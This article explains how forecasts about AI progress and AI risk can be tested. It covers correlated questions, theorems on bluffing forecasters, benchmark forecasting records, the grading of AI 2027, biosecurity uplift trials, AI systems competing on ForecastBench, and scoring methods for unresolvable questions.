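### One surprise, many questions

All these numbers depend on the assumption that the questions are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the others. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov consider this reasonable for markets on varied topics, but it is much less reasonable for questions about AI. AI Digest's 2025 survey included questions on tests of mathematics, machine-learning research, computer use and hacking, and one better training method could raise the results on all four. A forecaster who failed to foresee that method would be marked wrong four times for one mistake, while someone who was simply optimistic about AI progress would be marked right four times without knowing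 more than anyone else.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of questions. If the forecasting errors on any two of n questions have a correlation of c, the questions provide about as much information about average error as n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 236 questions are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. Adding more questions with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/c, which is ten here. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI questions, and it probably varies by subject and period, but even a correlation of 0.02 would reduce the effective number to about 41.

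Updating a forecast doesn't create an independent question. By 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's weekly dashboard will hold a couple of hundred forecasts from each AI model about whether a catastrophe will happen by that year, and all of them will resolve on the same outcome. Spreading questions over several years and unrelated subjects, such as chip exports, court cases and medical uses, gives more independent evidence than adding more questions about test scores in the same year.

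### Luck by selection

A large enough crowd of forecasters will include some with excellent records, even if nobody in it has any skill. Suppose 1,000 people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of Yes. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so we should expect about one perfect score and about eleven scores of nine or more. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, and a journalist who interviews only the winner may find someone who sincerely believes in their method but was only lucky.

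The simplest check is to give the winner ten new questions, on which a lucky guesser should get about five right. If new questions are not available, the standard of proof has to rise with the number of forecasters. With 1,000 guessers, 15 correct answers out of 15 would be convincing, since the chance that any of them gets that score by luck is about 3%. Readers therefore need to know how many forecasters took part, including those who dropped out after a bad start.

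### Passing a test without knowing anything

The forecasters discussed so far got good scores through skill or luck. Economists have also studied whether a forecaster who knows nothing could pass a test by bluffing. In their models, an examiner who doesn't know the true probabilities of a series of events tests whether a forecaster does.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a simple test, which checks only whether the forecaster's average probability matches the overall frequency of the events. A bluffer who knows nothing about the subject can pass it by keeping a running total of his forecasts minus the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. He says 100% when the total is below zero, 0% when it is above zero, and 50% when it is exactly zero. The total never moves more than 0.5 from zero, so after 100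 questions his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the true frequency.

A proper check of calibration would catch him, because many of his 100% forecasts would fail. But Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that a cleverer bluffer can pass that check too. Their bluffer repeatedly forecasts a yes-or-no event, such as daily rain. He sees each outcome before making the next forecast, and he chooses his forecasts partly at random. Over a long enough series, he can make his calibration error as small as he likes, with a probability as close to certainty as he likes, whatever the weather does.

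The bluffer needs the randomness because an opponent who controlled the weather could otherwise work out each forecast in advance. He could then make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the bluffer picks each forecast partly at random, the opponent has to choose the weather before he knows the forecast.

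Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a proof that treats forecasting as a game against this opponent:

1. Suppose the opponent has to announce his strategy first, including any dice he will roll to decide the weather.
2. The bluffer can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to, say, the nearest percentage point. Over a long enough period his forecasts will be nearly calibrated.
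3. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, applies here. If the bluffer has a good reply to every announced strategy, he also has a single random strategy that works against all of them.
4. He can use that strategy without any announcement, and so without knowing anything about the weather.

A harder test doesn't solve the problem. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) uses a similar argument to show that a bluffer can pass any test that meets a few reasonable conditions. The test must produce a result after a finite number of forecasts, use only the forecasts and the outcomes, and be very likely to pass anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. The bluffer needs to know the test, but keeping it secret offers little protection. According to Foster and Vohra, he can treat a secret test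 as a random choice among known ones, and the same argument applies.

More time doesn't help the examiner either. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that the bluffer can still pass when she can wait as long as she likes before rejecting him. This holds for any test that almost never rejects a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, provided it judges forecasters only on the forecasts they have made so far. Shmaya extended the result to practically every definable test of this kind, including those that never reach a verdict in finite time.

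These theorems rule out a pass mark that would certify a lone forecaster without any assumptions about the world. A proper scoring rule doesn't provide one either, as Foster and Vohra explain. The best achievable score depends on how predictable the events are, and the examiner would have to know that already. People are unlikely to fake a record on AI risk the way the bluffer in these theorems does, because that takes a long series of questions with an answer after each one, and most AI forecasters have a few dozen questions that resolve months or years later.

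### Ways around the theorems

Each way around these results gives up one of their assumptions. One option is to require more from the forecaster than a probability for the next event. *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2006) describes a test in which the forecaster must first give a complete theory, covering what he would predict after every possible sequence of events. He passes if the actual sequence falls in a set that has probability one under his theory but probability zero under most others. However a bluffer randomises, there are infinitely many sequences on which he is sure to fail.

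The test needs infinite data, and the proof that nobody can game it relies on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), by Olszewski and Sandroni, avoids the hypothesis but still requires a complete theory. Some later tests can reject a bluffer in finite time, though Foster and Vohra warn that this may take extremely long. Conditional forecasts about AI are small pieces of a complete theory, which would have to cover every possible order of breakthroughs, accidents and laws.

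A second option is to assume something about the events. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, accept only theories whose long-run frequencies a forecaster could learn from data. The forecaster must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction, and a bluffer cannot reliably pass. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, get a similar result when the order of the outcomes carries no information. These assumptions may suit road accidents, which happen at fairly steady rates, but they suit AI poorly because each new generation of models can change the rates.

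Limits on computing power can also stop a bluffer, since a strategy that exists in theory may take too much computation to carry out. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test in which the outcomes, written as zeros and ones, can spell out a large number followed by its prime factors. The test fails anyone who gave the correct factors too low a probability once the number had appeared. A forecaster who knows how the sequence arises passes easily, but a bluffer who could pass every time would have a fast way of factoring large numbers. Most computer scientists think that no such method exists for ordinary computers, and much commercial encryption depends on this. The paper also gives a version that would require the bluffer to solve even harder problems. Some tests are therefore safe from bluffers in practice, but they contain a hard computational problem,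 which an ordinary calibration check does not.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the pass mark with a contract whose payment depends on the outcomes. The goal is a contract that every informed forecaster would accept and every uninformed one would refuse. Earlier work showed that this is impossible if an expert is defined as someone who already knows which model of the world is correct, so the paper considers experts who learn as the data come in.

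### Rivals

The most practical reply is to test forecasters against each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed in 2008, according to Foster and Vohra, that a simple test can tell an informed expert from an uninformed one, with any desired reliability and within a fixed time. The test needs no complete theories and no prior knowledge of the events, but it assumes that one of the two experts knows the true probabilities.

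Their test can be understood as comparing likelihoods. The examiner starts with even odds on which expert is informed. After each outcome, she multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two experts gave to what happened. Suppose one expert always says 1% and her rival always says 3%. Each event that happens triples the odds in the rival's favour, and each one that doesn't happen cuts them by about 2%, so 54 questions without an event cancel out one event. If the true rate is 1%, the odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the expert who says 1% after about 325 questions on average.

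The logarithm of these odds is the difference between the experts' total logarithmic scores, so the comparison needs no new scoring rule. It is also hard to cheat, because if the first expert's probabilities are true, her rival has at most a 5% chance of ever getting ahead by 20 to 1, whatever strategy he uses. He can avoid falling behind only by staying close to her forecasts, in which case trusting him does little harm.

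*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which can be used with more than two experts. It checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts by the others. For example, on questions where one expert says 10% and another says 40%, the event should happen 10% of the time if the first is right. An informed expert is certain to pass over an infinite series, whatever the others do. With a few dozen AI questions, most combinations would come up only once or twice, leaving little data for checking calibration.

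Comparing forecasters cannot show that the winner knows the truth. Foster and Vohra report, from another paper by Olszewski and Sandroni, that when no expert is informed, all of them can pass a comparative test with false forecasts. This seriously limits what comparison can show about AI forecasts, because perhaps nobody knows the true probabilities. A comparison can still show which forecaster has done better, which readers need to know when choosing whom to consult.

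### A fair comparison

Organisers should therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, asked at the same time, and include a simple baseline. The baseline might be last year's frequency for similar events, a straight extension of the current trend, or the median forecast of a crowd. Ann's constant 20% is also a simple baseline, and it beat Cara's forecasts. If forecasters can skip questions, organisers should compare two forecasters only on questions both answered, since otherwise one could gain an advantage by skipping the hard ones.

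The organisers have to collect the baseline forecasts when they ask the questions. Nobody can find out later what a crowd or a group of superforecasters would have said, as Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) note in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on an AI forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Many existing tests of AI forecasters lack such a baseline.

The organisers should also report a 95% confidence interval with the result. Suppose two people answer the same 100 questions and one's Brier score is better by 0.02 on average. If the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval runs from 0.009 worse to 0.049 better, so the apparent winner may be the weaker forecaster. With 350 independent questions and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.004 to 0.036 better, and the advantage would be fairly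 clear. When the same news could affect several questions, the organisers should put them in one group and calculate the interval from the differences between groups, which usually makes it wider.

An interval also helps readers interpret claims that two forecasters are equally good. Alur and colleagues describe their system's results on one set of questions as "statistically indistinguishable from human superforecasters". The two could be almost equal, or there could have been too few questions to detect a difference. They also mention a series of AI forecasting contests with only 48 questions for comparing language models with people. Under Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions, 48 independent questions are enough to reliably detect an advantage of about 0.054 or more, so a model could be clearly worse than the people and still appear to tie with them.

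## What do the AI forecasting records show so far?

Most forecasters with a checkable record underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on tests, although some forecasts for a single year ahead came close. Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated what AI would do outside tests, and hardly any forecasts of serious harm have reached their target dates.

### Test scores

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had put on four AI results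 that later happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. If the results were independent, they would shift even odds on which group understood AI better to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But faster progress in language models probably explains all four results. If they count as one surprise, the odds are only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

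The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts had also expected faster progress on AI than the superforecasters did, and that made their AI forecasts more accurate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

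Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants still failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that assumes no change scores well on such questions, but it can never predict a change.

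Forecasters had underestimated MATH scores before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a prize contest in which forecasters expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%. The actual score was about 50%.

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey for 2025 came much closer. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results:

| Test | Best score at the start, including OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
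|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the four tests scored as percentages, the median forecast missed by about 10 percentage points on average. A forecast of no progress would have missed by about 30. The largest error was on Cybench, where some respondents argued that the tasks were hard but didn't look at how fast scores had been rising.

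The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly lucky. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was still open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

Some respondents also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Over the five tests, 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. However, the intervals cover only five outcomes, so a slightly better or worse year for AI could have changed the figure a lot.

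AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through X and its own newsletter, and they were far from representative of experts. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the five tests than those who expected them later, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The group's good results that year therefore shouldn't be treated as support for these views.

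Murphy and colleagues recruited a broader expert panel for the Forecasting Research Institute, made up of highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The monthly surveys began in June 2025, with funding from Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three. Forecasts from industry members did not differ systematically from those of the economists, computer scientists and policy specialists, though a small bias from working in the industry could have gone unnoticed.

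The panel's early record on test scores resembles the tournament's. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

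That error is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader commented under the article that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added two to that total.

### Revenue and public concern

AI Digest's respondents did worse on questions about the world outside tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales extended over a year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome.

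Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

The survey's respondents, who expected fast AI progress, underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. The median respondent thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Respondents had mixed results on the other questions that weren't about tests, which were about the risk levels OpenAI assigned to its own models.

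### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. It gives dates and quantities but not a probability for each claim, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that adding detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to be true. The overall timeline in *AI 2027* was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the authors began writing.

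In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 by pace. A pace of 100% means a quantity changed as fast as predicted, and 50% means half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 65%.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so these events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

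The 65% depends on several choices that the authors made after seeing the results:

- They averaged within each category before combining the categories. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, or a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they considered less informative.
- They had originally published a graph of coding time horizons with an error in it. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of their model.
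- They had predicted how much AI would speed up AI research, and later decided that their estimate for early 2025 had been too high. This made progress during the year look slow.

The AI Futures Project conceded in reply to a reader that the last choice may have been too harsh on the scenario. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said they had changed their minds mostly about the level of the speed-up and less about how fast it was growing. He added that OpenAI's revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario and that its valuation, which had been behind, had roughly caught up.

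Outsiders can grade a prediction differently from the forecasters who made it. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. Its authors credited Anthropic's Opus 4.1 with 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review, credited the same model with 80%, about three-fifths of the rise. The forecasters have posted their predictions and resolutions in a spreadsheet, so anyone can redo the calculation, and most of their grading choices made the scenario look worse.

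These grades barely test the scenario's warnings, because its most dangerous events come after 2025. One of the few early claims about danger was that the leading model could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. The authors judged this claim to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the risk levels of their models. The higher levels reflect the companies' assessments and are only indirect evidence of what a terrorist could do.

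### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Forecasts about biological weapons show that a test result may not match the practical danger. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to fix problems in virus experiments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk, most participants expected AI not to match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio established this within months of asking for the forecasts.

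Once o3 had matched the virologists, a reader could reasonably have taken the specialists' current estimate of the annual risk of a large epidemic to be their conditional forecast of 1.5% rather than their baseline of 0.3%.

A later experiment gave a reason for caution. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compare the results with forecasts by 77 people:

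| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages amount to about five people in the first group and four in the second. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit from the models. But if the median forecast of 27% had been right, about 20 people with access to the models would have succeeded. The superforecasters' predictions were the closest and the virologists' were the furthest off, but the groups of forecasters were small and statistical tests did not show a clear difference between them.

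Before they learned the result, these forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The earlier specialists had given the same estimate without the AI advance and predicted a fivefold increase with it. Although o3 had matched the virologists by the time of the second survey, the new forecasts did not show this increase. The comparison is loose because the surveys had different samples and the second also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell to 0.2%.

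The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025. Newer models may help more, and trained biologists might gain more from the same models. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with language models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### AI systems as forecasters

The reliability of the institute's automated risk dashboard depends partly on how well AI models forecast. The institute's ForecastBench project compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions are about published figures, such as share prices or economic statistics. Market questions come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

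The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's own panel expected this to take longer. The panel's median dates for AI beating the superforecasters, published in February 2026 and quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

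In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The best of these was a system by the company Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Overall, the institute could not statistically distinguish these systems from the superforecasters.

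Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within weeks. It benefits if customers doubt AI forecasts, but outsiders can check most of its arguments. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, mostly alone and with little updating. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, which makes them more accurate. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

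The company also objects to the questions. One question that was supposed to test judgement about unique events was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. AI systems may also do well on market questions by copying the market. The institute had itself found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

An independent calculation supports the worry about copying. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the forecasts of every ForecastBench entrant that had enough resolved market questions with the market prices it had received. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The two may therefore be level on these questions because neither adds much to the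 information already in the market price.

Early rankings can also be unstable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that none of the claims of parity it examined had ruled out noise or leaks, in which an AI system finds the answer to a past question online.

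Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer new questions each season, can discuss them with each other, and keep their forecasts hidden from the competing AI systems, or bots. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened, divided by the Pros' probability. A negative score means that the Pros were ahead. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest scores on 1 December 2026:

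| Season | Score of the bot team | Bots' probability for the outcome when the Pros gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The last column converts each average score into a typical gap. The Pros' lead in both 2026 seasons was small enough to be due to chance. The "large margin" over the bots that Good Judgment cited in July fits the early 2025 results better than the newer ones. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer. The result was also close only for a team of the ten best bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

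Given the results of both projects, the best AI systems probably now match skilled people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Risk forecasting often involves harder, conditional questions, such as how much a new law would reduce the chance of an accident. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. The institute had also planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline.

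### Forecasts of harm

A policymaker can reasonably use a well-informed group's median forecast to estimate next year's AI test scores, while allowing for an error of 10 or 20 percentage points and for faster progress than the group expects. Using the group's record to support its estimate of the risk of catastrophe is much harder to justify.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their forecasts of every long-run risk it examined. If the more accurate forecasters had mostly been worried about extinction, or mostly relaxed, readers would have had a reason to favor their view. The result is weak evidence that no link exists, because 38 questions, several of them about the same surprise, cannot reliably rank people by accuracy. A ranking that is partly luck would hide much of any real link.

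Long-run forecasts also change too much for all of them to be accurate. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two rounds a year apart.

None of the forecasts of harm that the expert panel made in May and June 2026 has been scored yet. On a related question, the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That question nearly resolved on 12 June, two days after the survey closed, when the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because both models were already public.

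Data on cybercrime losses will be available sooner than data on most other harms. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. For 2026, the median expert forecast was $25 billion if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The FBI will publish its 2026 figure years before anyone knows which condition held, so a strict grader will have to wait until 2030 to choose which forecast to score. The figure will also include fraud unrelated to AI.

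The tournament's next large group of questions also resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover deaths from nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Most participants thought an existential catastrophe by 2030 was very unlikely, so if none happens, worried and unworried participants will both score well on those questions.

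## Can forecasts of a catastrophe be tested before it happens?

Nobody has found a way to show in advance whether a probability of catastrophe is right. Researchers have proposed several substitutes. Some reward forecasters based on how their answers compare with other people's, and others use earlier events or smaller steps that people can check. These methods can make forecasters work harder and reveal why they disagree, but so far a government can't use them to determine whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%.

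### Why ordinary scoring fails

Suppose a sponsor offers to pay an actuary in 2051 according to the Brier score of her forecast that AI will cause human extinction by 2050. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to pay her, so her score only matters to her if humanity survives. In that case, a forecast of r scores r², and lower scores are better, so she does best by saying 0% whatever she believes. If she believes the chance is 10%, for example, saying so would give her a score of 0.01 instead of 0.

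Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check, and describes the same problem in business. An employee whose firm pays her at the end of the quarter has a reason to report no risk of bankruptcy, since a bankrupt firm won't pay her anyway. A sponsor who scores only a random tenth of all forecasts still rewards honesty, because the chance of a check doesn't depend on the outcome, whereas extinction would prevent any check.

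If a catastrophe leaves survivors, they can score the forecasts of it, but too late to help anyone decide what to do about it. A single outcome is also weak evidence of which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2050 a 2% chance and another gives it 20%. If 2050 passes without one, even odds between the two forecasters shift only to about 1.2 to 1 in favor of the first.

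### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasts against the judgement of other skilled forecasters when the outcome is not yet known. Organisers recruit people with strong track records and divide them into two separate teams. The closer a forecaster comes to the other team's median, the larger her prize. If she expects the other team to research the question honestly, her best guess about their answer should be her best guess about the truth.

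The paper illustrates the danger of laziness with three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win only if they all give the same answer, whichever it is, so they could win by all saying zero. But if two of them know that the third always does the modelling, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same figure, they can win only by doing the modelling too.

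In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of the month. The first group competed for prizes for accuracy, the second group competed for prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third group entered a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the first group did slightly better than the second.

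This was an easier test than forecasting extinction would be. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting the forecasts of a group they had reason to think was better than they were, and the superforecasters were competing to match real outcomes. Two teams forecasting extinction could check their forecasts only against each other's.

The main weakness is that the scoring method doesn't penalize a bias that both teams share. If both say 0.1%, everyone gets a perfect score even if the true chance is 5%. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from people with strong records. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress on tests, so a forecaster could reasonably expect them to do it again.

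The prize would then reward her for hiding her own view. In the paper's mathematical model, a forecaster who cares about the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the answer she expects from the others. Suppose she believes 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. She reports (10 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 2.8%. A larger prize would move her closer to 1%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that everyone gets unbiased information, so no forecaster expects the others to be wrong in a particular direction.

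Private information causes a similar problem. Karger and colleagues give the example of an article in an uncommon language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it can safely use it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer's unpublished test results, which the other team may have no way to find.

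### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a scoring method that he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will pick each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for someone who picks answer k is

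ln(x<sub>k</sub> / p<sub>k</sub>) + a × Σ x<sub>j</sub> ln(q<sub>j</sub> / x<sub>j</sub>).

x<sub>k</sub> is the share of people who picked answer k, and p<sub>k</sub> is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The second term, a sum over all the answers, measures the accuracy of the respondent's own predictions, q<sub>j</sub>. It is zero if the predictions are perfect and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses the weight a.

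Suppose 100 experts say whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is above 5%. Thirty say Yes and 70 say No, while their predictions of those shares have geometric means of 20% for Yes and 78% for No. Leaving aside the score's second term, each expert who said Yes scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41, and each who said No scores ln(0.70 / 0.78) = −0.11.

Answering honestly is the best strategy because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the example of tax cheats, who tend to estimate a higher rate of cheating than honest taxpayers do. Similarly, a worried expert will probably expect more of her colleagues to be worried than a calm expert does. She therefore expects the group's average prediction to underestimate the share of Yes answers, which makes Yes her best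 answer. By the same reasoning, the calm expert's best answer is No.

The proof needs strong assumptions. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists four:

- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed.
- Those beliefs treat all respondents alike.
- Once the true distribution is fixed, one person's opinion gives no further information about another's.
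- The group is so large that one person's answer hardly affects the totals.

Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet the conditions for the proof, since people who hold the same opinion often make very different predictions. Small panels can have worse problems. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the method to train language models, reports that other researchers found a case with three respondents in which honesty is not the best strategy. Scores also have no lower limit when someone predicts 0% or 100%. The paper adds that honesty has less of an advantage when the distribution of opinions is public knowledge, or when people give the same answer for different reasons. Both conditions are likely with AI risk, because surveys of experts are widely published and two people who say 10% may fear different events.

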